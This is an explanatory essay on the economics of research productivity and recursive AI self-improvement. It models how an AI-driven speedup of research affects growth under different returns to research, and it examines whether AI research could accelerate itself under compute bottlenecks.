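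*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the growth ratio to language models as one part of a test for self-sustaining acceleration. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this efficiency triples each year. The numbers of staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3, or about 1.

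The denominator of this ratio is partly an assumption, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that AI systems use to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster now than in the years when Ho and colleagues measured efficiency.

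Tadepalli gets a similar figure, 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52), by dividing the growth of efficiency on a fixed set of tasks by the growth of research input. The estimates of efficiency growth he compares differ by an order of magnitude.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on scale?

This disagreement may arise partly because some algorithms save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed its improvements one at a time to see how much more computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made it only 7.9 times as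 efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network. Including published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gain from switching to early Transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. Including gains that don't depend on scale, the total was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of the total depended on scale.

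If this is right, some of what looks like the result of research is the result of larger training runs. The ratio would then be too high for a world where AI does more research but the computing power for training stops growing. The effect is large, even if research input grows threefold a year in every case:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | at most 1.5× | at most 0.4 |
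| Largest runs, reconstructed (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1× | 0.7 |
| Initial training on text (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of training (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of training (Anson Ho, 2026) | 10× | 2.1 |

The rate for small runs is an average over 11 years, during which the total gain was less than 100-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the last three rates, among others.

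Scale also makes A harder to determine. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent Transformers, trained with increasing amounts of computing power, improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but have a constant twofold advantage over a standard Transformer.

Their experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than commercial models, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which may be important, and innovations after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past progress favoured large runs but points out that researchers had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that work at scale, because their computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, and they have already had some success with these.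 The same paper estimates that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.5-fold for small runs.

### How errors move the estimate

Even perfect data on a steadily growing field would give only the ratio of λ to β. A ratio of one third fits a λ of 1 with a β of 3, but also a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5. Estimating λ and β separately requires periods when research effort and results moved differently. Stockfish had such periods, and the full equation gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48.

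A projection can still use the ratio alone if it treats λ the same way throughout. Suppose AI raises effective research input 3.3-fold. If λ is 1, the initial surge is also 3.3-fold, and with a β of 3, A ends up 49 percent higher. If λ is 0.5, the surge is only 1.8-fold, but β is 1.5, so A again ends up 49 percent higher. Combining the 3.3-fold surge with the β of 1.5 would more than double A. Most published values of β assume that λ is 1, so they should be used with a surge calculated on the same assumption. This gives the right eventual level of A, but how fast A gets there still depends on β itself.

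The estimated return is too high when measured research input grows more slowly than actual input. This happens when the count leaves out fast-growing inputs such as computing power or discoveries borrowed from neighbouring fields. Missing a constant share of the input doesn't bias the estimate, which depends only on growth rates. The estimate is too low when measured input grows too fast, for example if laboratories hire less able people as they expand but the data count everyone equally. Counting only the specialists in a new field also lowers the estimate, because their number starts near zero and grows much faster than the wider research community that also contributes.

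Overstating the growth of A has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. In Jones's rough accounting, 0.3 percentage points of the 1.3 percent annual growth in US TFP came from better allocation rather than new ideas, and removing that share would cut the US ratio from 0.27 to about 0.21. The measurement problem can be far worse for other countries. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that China's TFP grew by 3.6 percent a year after 1978 and another that its growth was close to zero. In software, progress can be faster on a narrow benchmark than on the wider task it represents, which makes the return look too high.

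Reverse causation is harder to correct for. Money and people move into fields that look promising, so research effort may grow because progress is fast. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate this from the effect of effort on progress in their chess data and did not find one. They think their estimate could be too high or too low as a result.

The ratio equals λ/β only when growth is steady, so an AI surge also distorts the estimate. In an economy where λ is 1 and β is 3, research input might grow by 3 percent a year and A by 1 percent. If AI then suddenly triples the rate of progress, a year later A will be growing by nearly 3 percent a year, while research input will again be growing by 3 percent. The ratio will be close to 1, though the true return is still one third, and the ratio will stay too high until growth has fallen back. If the analyst counts AI as research input, a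 period that begins just before the surge gives an estimate that is too low, because R has tripled and A has barely changed. Data from before the surge are therefore safer to use than data from the years just after it.

### Values for a projection

For the whole economy, the evidence supports a return to research of about 0.2 to 0.35. With λ at 1, this means a β between 3 and 5, so the usual choice of 3 is at the optimistic end. For AI software, a return of about 1 is a reasonable central value, but anything from 0.4 to 2 is possible, which puts β between 0.5 and 2.5. The lower half of that range of returns is more appropriate if computing power for training stops growing. A return above 1 can't last indefinitely because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, AI progress will eventually reach computational and physical limits, though nobody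 knows how far away they are.

The economy as a whole has a lower return to research partly because it combines fields as different as semiconductors and corn farming. Jones suggests that new ideas may be much harder to find in education and construction than in semiconductors.

Much of the gap, however, comes from the units. Tripling algorithmic efficiency cuts the computing power needed to train the same model to a third, which is worth far less than tripling everything an economy produces from its labour and capital. If a model's usefulness rose only with the square root of its training efficiency, a return of 1 measured in efficiency would be a return of 0.5 measured in usefulness, and β would be 2 instead of 1. A β estimated for algorithms therefore applies only to algorithms, not to the whole economy.

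## Calculating the path of growth after the initial surge

The surge m, the difficulty parameter β and the field's old growth rate g* are enough to calculate growth in every later year if nothing else changes. In the simplest case, AI multiplies the speed of research once, and research input otherwise keeps growing at its old rate, n.

### A one-off surge, step by step

After the surge, the growth rate is

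g = m · R^λ · A^(−β)

R^λ grows at the rate λn, and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. On the old balanced growth path these two cancelled, so λn = βg*. The growth rate itself therefore changes at the rate

(dg/dt)/g = β(g* − g)

Suppose A used to grow by 1 percent a year, β is 3 and AI makes research four times as fast. The growth rate jumps to 4 percent and immediately starts falling by 9 percent a year, reaching about 3.7 percent after one year. By the time it is down to 2 percent, it is falling by only 3 percent a year.

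The rest of the path is easier to find from 1/g, the number of years it would take to double A by adding the same amount every year. That is 25 years when growth is 4 percent and 100 years when it is 1 percent. From the equation above, 1/g changes at the rate

d(1/g)/dt = βg* · (1/g* − 1/g)

The gap between 1/g and its final value thus shrinks by the same percentage, βg*, each year. In the example, the gap starts at 75 years and shrinks by 3 percent a year. After ten years the gap is about 56 years, so 1/g is about 44 years and growth is 2.25 percent.

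In general the gap starts at (1/g*)(1 − 1/m) and has shrunk by a factor of e^(−βg*t) after t years. Subtracting it from 1/g* and inverting the result gives

g(t) = g* · m / [m − (m − 1) · e^(−βg*t)]

To find the level of A, compare this world with one that never had the surge, where g* = R^λ · A_old^(−β). Research input is the same in both, so dividing one growth equation by the other leaves g/g* = m · (A/A_old)^(−β). Rearranged, with g(t) put in, this is

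A/A_old = [m − (m − 1) · e^(−βg*t)]^(1/β)

The exponential term shrinks toward zero over time, so growth returns to g*. A ends up m^(1/β) times as high as it would have been without the speedup.

With an old growth rate of 1 percent and a fourfold surge, growth develops as follows. The figures in brackets are A as a multiple of its level without AI.

| Years after the surge | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0 |
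|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% (1.00) | 4.0% (1.00) | 4.0% (1.00) |
| 5 | 2.8% (1.12) | 3.5% (1.15) | 4.0% (1.16) |
| 10 | 2.25% (1.21) | 3.1% (1.29) | 4.0% (1.35) |
| 25 | 1.55% (1.37) | 2.4% (1.66) | 4.0% (2.12) |
| 50 | 1.2% (1.49) | 1.8% (2.18) | 4.0% (4.48) |
| 100 | 1.04% (1.57) | 1.4% (2.90) | 4.0% (20.1) |
| Eventually | 1.0% (1.59) | 1.0% (4.00) | 4.0% (no limit) |

After thirty years, growth is still 2.25 percent if β is 1, but 1.4 percent if β is 3, which is less than half a point above the old rate.

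All three columns start from the same old growth rate of 1 percent, so they imply different past growth in research input. With λ at 1, research input had to grow by 3 percent a year to sustain that rate in the first column, by 1 percent in the second, and not at all in the third. If β were zero and research input kept growing by 3 percent a year, the scale effect would raise growth from 4 percent to 5.4 percent after ten years and 18 percent after fifty.

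### How long the surge lasts

Charles Jones (2021) solves the same equation and calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway back to its old rate. If growth jumps from 1 percent to 4 percent, this takes 4 years when β is 5, 7 years when β is 3, 22 years when β is 1 and 112 years when β is 0.2. If growth jumps only to 2 percent, it takes 8, 14, 41 and 203 years for the same values of β. Larger surges fade faster because they use up the easier discoveries sooner. The level of A responds more slowly than growth. When m is 4 and β is 3, A takes about 13 years to make half of its eventual gain, measured in logarithms.

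The half-life of 112 years comes from combining the β of semiconductors with a growth rate of 1 percent, though chip density grew by 35 percent a year. Jones notes that a higher growth rate shortens the half-life. At 35 percent, a fourfold surge in chip research would lose half its effect on growth in about three years.

This is because the speed of the return, βg*, equals λn, the growth rate of effective research input. A fourfold surge gives a field as much effective research as it would otherwise have had ln 4/(λn) years later. When research input grows by 3 percent a year and λ is 1, the surge brings forward 46 years of ordinary growth, which at 1 percent a year makes A 59 percent higher. In chips, where research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, a fourfold surge brings forward 20 years of Moore's law, which is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000.

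A surge adds fewer years of progress in a field whose research effort was already growing fast. In AI research, where staff and chips have roughly tripled each year, a single fourfold surge would add only about 15 months of progress, assuming the tripling would otherwise have continued.

How a surge looks over time also depends on whether one measures progress in absolute amounts or in percentages. In Benjamin Jones's analysis of the longer run, the absolute gain each year matters for some outcomes, perhaps including years of life expectancy, and long-run gains can then exceed the initial ones if β is below 1. For other outcomes the percentage gain matters, and a surge fades whenever β is above zero. His examples of these are Moore's law, the similar law for the falling price of solar panels, and GDP per person.

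The transition formula implies that the yearly addition to A starts m times as large as it would be without AI and ends m^(1/β) times as large. After a fourfold surge, this multiple falls from 4 to 1.6 if β is 3, stays at 4 if β is 1, and rises from 4 to 16 if β is 0.5. The percentage growth rate returns to its old value in all three cases. A surge can therefore last in a projection of life expectancy, which is measured in years, even where it would fade in a projection of productivity growth, which is measured in percent.

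### What must continue for growth to stay high

AI could also enter the equation as an input that keeps growing, or it could change β itself. The path of growth and the conditions for it to continue are different in each case.

A one-off multiplier on research input raises A permanently but raises growth only temporarily. Holding growth at 4 percent with β at 3 and λ at 1 would require effective research input to grow by 12 percent a year. If it already grows by 3 percent, AI would have to supply the other 9 percentage points, which amounts to another fourfold increase every 15 years. In a field where AI does half the tasks and θ is −1, AI can multiply research input by at most four, however well it does those tasks, so each new surge would require AI to take over more tasks.

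Now suppose that AI does not speed up research at once but adds an input that grows quickly. Let computing power take a steady 20 percent of research spending and grow by 30 percent a year, while the other inputs grow by 3 percent. Weighting each by its share of spending, as for any mix of inputs, gives a balanced growth rate of

λ(0.2 · 30% + 0.8 · 3%)/β = 2.8%

with λ at 1 and β at 3. This is a growth effect, since the old rate was 1 percent. It arrives slowly, because effective research has to accumulate before it makes a difference. Growth is 1.6 percent after ten years and 2.3 percent after 25. For about the first 16 years, growth is lower than it would be after the fourfold one-off surge, and from then on it is higher.

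Computing power adds 1.8 points to growth permanently only if it keeps growing by 30 percent a year and keeps its 20 percent share of spending. The share stays constant only if θ is zero, so that people and computing power substitute for each other moderately well. If θ is −1, each extra computer adds less because people become the scarce input. Computing power's share would drop to 6 percent in five years and below 2 percent in ten. Decades of 30 percent growth in computing power would then raise research input by only 25 percent in total, and A would end up 8 percent higher, with no permanent increase in growth.

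The remaining possibility is that AI lowers β. Discoveries get harder partly because researchers must master more past knowledge before they can add to it. In what Benjamin Jones calls the burden-of-knowledge view, each person can know only a shrinking share of what humanity knows, so researchers specialise more and more narrowly. AI that draws on many fields at once might ease this burden. Jones mentions GNoME, an AI tool for finding new materials, as an early sign of this, but he keeps the effect of past discoveries constant in his model and does not estimate how much AI might change it.

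If β fell from 3 to 2 while research input kept growing by 3 percent a year, the balanced growth rate would rise from 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Actual growth would stay the same at first if the change made only future discoveries easier.

| Years | One-off fourfold surge | Computing power growing 30% a year, steady 20% share | β falls from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.25% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
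| 25 | 1.55% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.35% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

A fall in β would still be almost impossible to see in growth data after ten years. The fall would last only if AI's help increased as knowledge accumulated. An AI system that only made today's literature easier to master would give researchers a one-off boost, and the burden of knowledge would then start growing again from a lower level. Sustained growth would also require research input to keep growing, as it does with any positive β.

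### Steady growth from continuing automation

The task model of research contains a version of the growing input that works even when θ is negative. Aghion, Jones and Jones first consider a single increase in the share of research tasks that machines do. As machines accumulate, people become the scarce input, and the flow of new ideas becomes proportional to the number of researchers. The added automation lets researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, which multiplies their output once. This has a level effect if β is above zero and a growth effect if β is zero. If θ were zero, a single increase would raise long-run growth, because an input that can accumulate would become permanently more important. If θ were above zero, growth would explode without any new automation, which is one reason they treat negative values as the natural case.

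They then let automation continue. Each year machines take over the same fraction, q, of the tasks that people still do. People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and a constant number of researchers concentrates on a shrinking set of tasks. In the notation used here, the long-run growth rate of A is

g = [q(1 − θ)/(−θ) + n]/β

where n is now the growth in the number of researchers. With θ at −1 the first term is 2q. Halving the remaining human tasks puts twice as many researchers on each one, and it also halves the number of tasks that hold the project back, so research runs four times as fast. This is the ceiling on m from the task model, 1/(1−γ)², rising at a steady rate.

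If machines take over 3 percent of the remaining tasks every year and β is 3, A grows by 2 percent a year even with a constant number of researchers. If people now do half the tasks, they would do 11 percent of them after fifty years and 2.5 percent after a hundred. Growth stays at 2 percent only as long as automation continues at this rate. When it stops, growth falls back towards n/β, and when machines do every task, the formula no longer applies.

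The result also requires machines to remain plentiful. In this example the effective input of researchers grows by 6 percent a year, so the stock of research machines must grow faster than that or they become the bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues note that their condition holds, for example, when β is below 1. When β is 3, an economy whose productivity grows by 2 percent a year would not normally build up machines at more than 6 percent a year, so research would need an input, such as computing power, that grows much faster than the rest of the economy.

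Charles Jones points out that computers, lasers, laboratory equipment and the internet have been automating research for a hundred years or more, yet US growth has not risen. He adds that nobody knows what growth would have been without them. It might have slowed, in which case automation has already been offsetting the growing difficulty of research. But the record does not support projecting that automation at its past pace will raise growth above its past rate. Growth would rise only if machines took over the remaining tasks faster than they used to.

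### Three models with AI as its own field

The calculations so far treat AI as arriving from outside. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) instead let AI knowledge accumulate alongside general knowledge, and build three models of how one helps the other.

In one model, AI raises λ by helping researchers rule out dead ends, so that parallel efforts overlap less. λ increases with the logarithm of AI knowledge. If the number of researchers grows, the growth rate of general knowledge rises without limit. If the number is constant, the growth rate settles at a level proportional to the growth rate of AI knowledge. If the number falls, growth collapses. The growth rate rises without limit in the first case because the model lets λ increase forever. Once λ is well above 1, doubling the number of researchers far more than doubles their results,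 and there is little reason to expect this from AI that only reduces duplication.

In another model, by Almeida and colleagues, AI makes other researchers more productive and itself improves through research, which general knowledge makes more productive. They set β at 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for AI, with λ at 0.8 in both and the number of researchers growing by 1 percent a year. In the long run, general knowledge then grows by 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 percent. Without AI, general knowledge would grow by only 0.26 percent a year at the same values, so the feedback between the two fields makes it grow about six times as fast. Both rates are still proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers, so halving that rate would halve them.

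They report long-run growth of −1.6 percent when the number of researchers declines by 1 percent a year. But growth can't be negative in their equation, because any positive number of researchers adds to the stock of knowledge and nothing reduces it. Growth would approach zero instead.

They also simulate the path for the United States, using official projections in which population growth falls from 0.5 percent to −1 percent over the century. Growth in AI knowledge first far exceeds its long-run rate and then drops quickly. The overshoot lasts around ten years, close to what the transition formula gives at a β of 3. With a β of 0.2 for general knowledge and 0.14 for AI, the overshoot is smaller and lasts longer. The simulation uses the same mechanism in a larger model, so it confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence. The height of the overshoot is less reliable than its shape because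 it depends on the starting stocks of the two kinds of knowledge, which have no natural unit.

Their remaining model lets AI reduce β, building on the idea of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that AI can predict which combinations of existing knowledge are worth trying. β falls as AI knowledge grows relative to general knowledge. In the long run the two grow at the same rate, so β stops falling. Growth then depends on population again, unless β has already reached zero. The calibration is hard to accept because it puts long-run growth near 15 percent at the start of the century, while their equation for AI knowledge, with the same parameters and population growth of 0.5 percent, allows a steady rate of only about 0.4 percent.

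The useful result is qualitative. Almeida and colleagues find explosive growth only for particular combinations of parameters, such as a negative β for AI knowledge. Where growth settles to a steady rate, the growth rate of the number of researchers still determines it.

### If the old growth rate was temporary

A projection in which growth returns to g* assumes that research input would have kept growing at its old rate. That assumption is doubtful for the United States, because Charles Jones traces most past growth to level effects, which eventually run out. Schooling, for example, rose by almost a year per decade through the twentieth century, but the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s.

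Jones's figure for research works like the example with a β of 3. He assumes that a permanent 1 percent rise in research input raises income by a third of a percent, and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. The research share rose by 2 percent a year, so research input grew by 3 percent a year and new ideas contributed about 1 percentage point of annual growth, a third of it from labour force growth. Once the research share stops rising, research input grows by 1 percent a year and the long-run growth of A falls to 0.33 percent. Since the other sources of growth also end, his framework implies long-run growth in living standards of 0.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

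Growth in the number of researchers has already slowed in rich countries. According to Jones, research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from then until 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth slowed from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If these changes were permanent, long-run economic growth would slow by the same proportion, about a third. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones is unsure how to count Chinese research, because some of it has gone into catching up with existing technology.

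The same fourfold surge, from the same old growth rate of 1 percent, therefore leads to very different places depending on what happens to the rest of research input. With β at 3 and λ at 1, growth after the surge is:

| Years after the surge | Research input grows 3% a year | Grows 1% a year | Stays constant | Shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.25% | 1.95% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
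| 25 | 1.55% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.85% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.75% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0% | 0% |

Jones's general solution can be used to calculate these paths. Whatever the history of research, A^β rises each year by β times that year's effective research. With constant research input, growth is back at its old rate after 25 years and then falls below it. In the last three columns, the surge masks a decline, so someone who saw only the first two decades could easily conclude that growth was returning to normal. AI would still have made the world richer. If research input shrinks by 1 percent a year, A levels off at 2.4 times its present level with the surge and at 1.6 times without it.

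Jones's long-run figure of 0.3 percent is uncertain. He can't find both the return to research and the growth of the research share from one number, the contribution of ideas to growth, so he has to assume the return. He uses a third, but studies of immigration to the United States and of East Germans who settled in West Germany give values between 0.7 and 1.3 for the corresponding effect. At those values, a labour force growing by 1 percent a year would sustain growth of 0.7 to 1.3 percent. Jones suspects that these studies partly measure activity moving from one region to another, which cancels out across a whole country.

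Much of the world's talent is also unused. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work full-time in research. If development in countries such as China and India tripled that number, incomes in Jones's model would eventually be 44 percent higher, and a sevenfold rise would make them 91 percent higher. Jones estimates that half of this effect, spread over a century, would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Like a one-off surge from AI, this would be a level effect, but it would happen slowly.

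If the number of researchers stops growing, AI has to supply all the growth in research input to sustain the old growth rate. If the human part of research stops growing and computing power keeps a 20 percent share, computing power must grow by 15 percent a year indefinitely to hold the growth of A at 1 percent. If θ is −1 and AI takes over no new tasks, no growth rate of computing power is high enough to do this.

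## Testing whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

The calculations so far have treated AI's help to research as independent of the research results, but in AI research the help depends on them. A is again algorithmic efficiency. When A rises, a laboratory gets more capable models for the same money and can use them to look for better algorithms. Research input, R, therefore rises whenever A does, even if the numbers of people and chips stay the same.

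*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, explains that AI progress can slow down even when AI does all the research, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", although the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. The paper uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in staff, chips or any other outside input.

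### The condition for acceleration

The loop has two links. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in A makes models u percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capability adds v percent to research effort. R then rises in proportion to A^(uv). Putting this into g = R^λ · A^(−β) gives

g ∝ A^(λuv − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λuv is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the paper's condition:

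(λ/β) · v · u > 1

The first factor is the return to research, the second is the response of research effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to algorithms. Their product, the strength of the loop, is the share of the growing difficulty of research that AI's help offsets. At 0.5, AI offsets half, and growth slows unless more people and chips make up the rest. At 1, growth is constant. Above 1, every gain in A raises the growth rate for as long as the three factors keep their values. In effect, the loop replaces β with β − λuv, which can be negative even though β is positive.

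Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe the same threshold in terms of doublings. Growth accelerates if doubling the cumulative inputs more than doubles the output. Their historical example is the feedback between people and ideas that Kremer studied. World population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. They think AI software has roughly a 50 percent chance of passing this threshold by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

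### Fully automated research with a fixed number of chips

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, and A determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Doubling A then doubles R, so u · v is 1 and the strength of the loop is just λ/β. Let A triple each year at first, and let λ be 1. The growth rate changes according to

dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²

So 1/g changes by a constant β − λ each year, starting from 0.91 years. If λ/β is 0.8, β is 1.25, so 1/g rises by 0.25 a year and the growth rate halves in about 3.6 years. If λ/β is 1.2, β is 0.83, so 1/g falls by 0.17 a year and reaches zero after about 5.5 years, when growth would be infinite.

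| Years | A with λ/β = 0.8 | A with λ/β = 1 | A with λ/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 27 | 120 |
| 4 | 19 | 81 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.7 million |

After one year the three paths are still close together. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to tenfold a year, so nobody could use a year of data to tell the paths apart.

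The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, both times double. If automation starts with a tenfold surge, both times fall to a tenth, so growth halves in about four months or runs away in less than seven. The calculation also assumes that research needs no computing power except to run the AI researchers, that any number of them can work at once, and that A has no upper limit. But it leaves out the possibility that AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this kind of model a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound for that reason.

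### Is the loop strong enough today?

While people still do much of the work, the strength of the loop depends on all three factors. The return to research for AI software is about 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures how capability responds to better algorithms using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Past models scored about 15 points higher for each tenfold increase in training computing power. If better algorithms work just like more computing power, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

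At a return of 1, those 7 points must triple research effort to keep growth constant, which is about 15 percent more effort per point (0.154 in natural logarithms). With any larger increase, the acceleration sustains itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive to keep growth constant.

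Nobody has measured the remaining factor, but the paper makes a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes the loop 0.56 times as strong as the threshold requires. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to multiply research effort almost 12-fold.

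The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and staff are only one input to research. If staff account for a third of the budget and θ, the bottleneck parameter, is zero, quadrupling their productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

The average can also understate the current response, which the paper argues is increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain in staff productivity rose from twofold to fourfold within the last four of the 16 points, the current figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. The laboratories' own measures are also rising. Anthropic reported that its models made better research decisions than its researchers in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

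The threshold falls as the return to research rises. At a return of 0.4, the bottom of the plausible range, it is 38 percent per point. At 2.1, which corresponds to the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, it is 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. In a METR research note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

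The paper also suggests using budgets to check how much research effort responds to better models. Older data imply that a model one point better is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the previous one. The effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at 30 percent, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget this way to reach the threshold, and at 15 percent it would have to spend all of it. No laboratory publishes this share, but it seems to be rising quickly, since the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

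Greater capability can also help by improving a model's research taste, meaning its judgment about which experiments to run. A model with better taste gets more out of each unit of computing power used for experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates that among recent models this gain doubles every 4.6 points, or about 15 percent per point. The effect counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments AI directs, so taste alone would barely reach the threshold even if that share were 100 percent. But taste adds to the effect of running more and better copies. In a laboratory that spent half its budget on AI researchers and half on experiments they directed, the two effects together would total 15 to 23 percent per point.

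*TasteVal* also puts its estimate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better research taste alone can set off a runaway loop once AI has automated all coding. The loop starts in 88 percent of simulations with this estimate, compared with 51 percent with an existing set of parameters in which taste improves more slowly. The result depends on recent improvement continuing at the same rate, and on assumptions about the parts of taste that the test doesn't measure.

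### More tasks, or more work per chip

Tadepalli uses a task model to split the response of research effort into two parts. AI can take over more research tasks, which he calls capability, or do more work per chip on the tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. He holds the number of people and chips fixed and derives a separate condition for each part.

The efficiency condition requires each doubling of cumulative research to at least double the AI labour that the chips supply. At his estimated return of 1.07, a doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The capability condition applies the same test to the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research. From the growth of METR's time horizons, counting only the 46 percent that came from better software, he estimates a return of 3.45, so each doubling of research raises that ceiling 11-fold.

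Growth depends on whichever of efficiency and capability improves less, because the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same AI labour is spread over more tasks if only capability improves. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The capability return would still be about 1.35 if research tasks could not substitute for each other.

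Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The central estimate of 1.07 is fragile for another reason. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the growth of research staff alone, about 2.4-fold a year. If growing computing power also contributed to past progress, some of that progress should be attributed to it. If staff account for a third of research input and chips, which grew 3.3-fold a year, account for the rest, the return falls to about 0.85 and the efficiency condition fails. His model also omits the computing power used for experiments, which he describes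 as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### The case for and against a shortage of experiments

How much this omission matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates don't settle this, because the elasticity of substitution was 2.58 for total computing power and about zero for experiments close to the size of the newest models.

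The elasticity makes a large difference in a software-only loop, where AI labour multiplies while the chips stay the same. In a comment, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing power in 2024. With those proportions, a thousandfold increase in research labour would raise research effort about 240-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, 17-fold at an elasticity of 1 (θ = 0), and only 2.3-fold at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61. At an elasticity of zero, research effort would not rise at all.

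Epoch AI has argued that if experiments and insight are complements, a software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power became the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research, but noted that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to substitute for each other. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5, though some who raised computing power saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve.

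Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and disputes Epoch's argument. One reason to doubt strong complementarity is that it has an implausible implication about the past. Since 2012, computing power for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and the labour of AI researchers by only three or four. If the formula with θ = −1 and OpenAI's proportions held over that whole range, computing power would have been so scarce in 2012 that 99 percent of the researchers could have left without slowing progress by even 1 percent.

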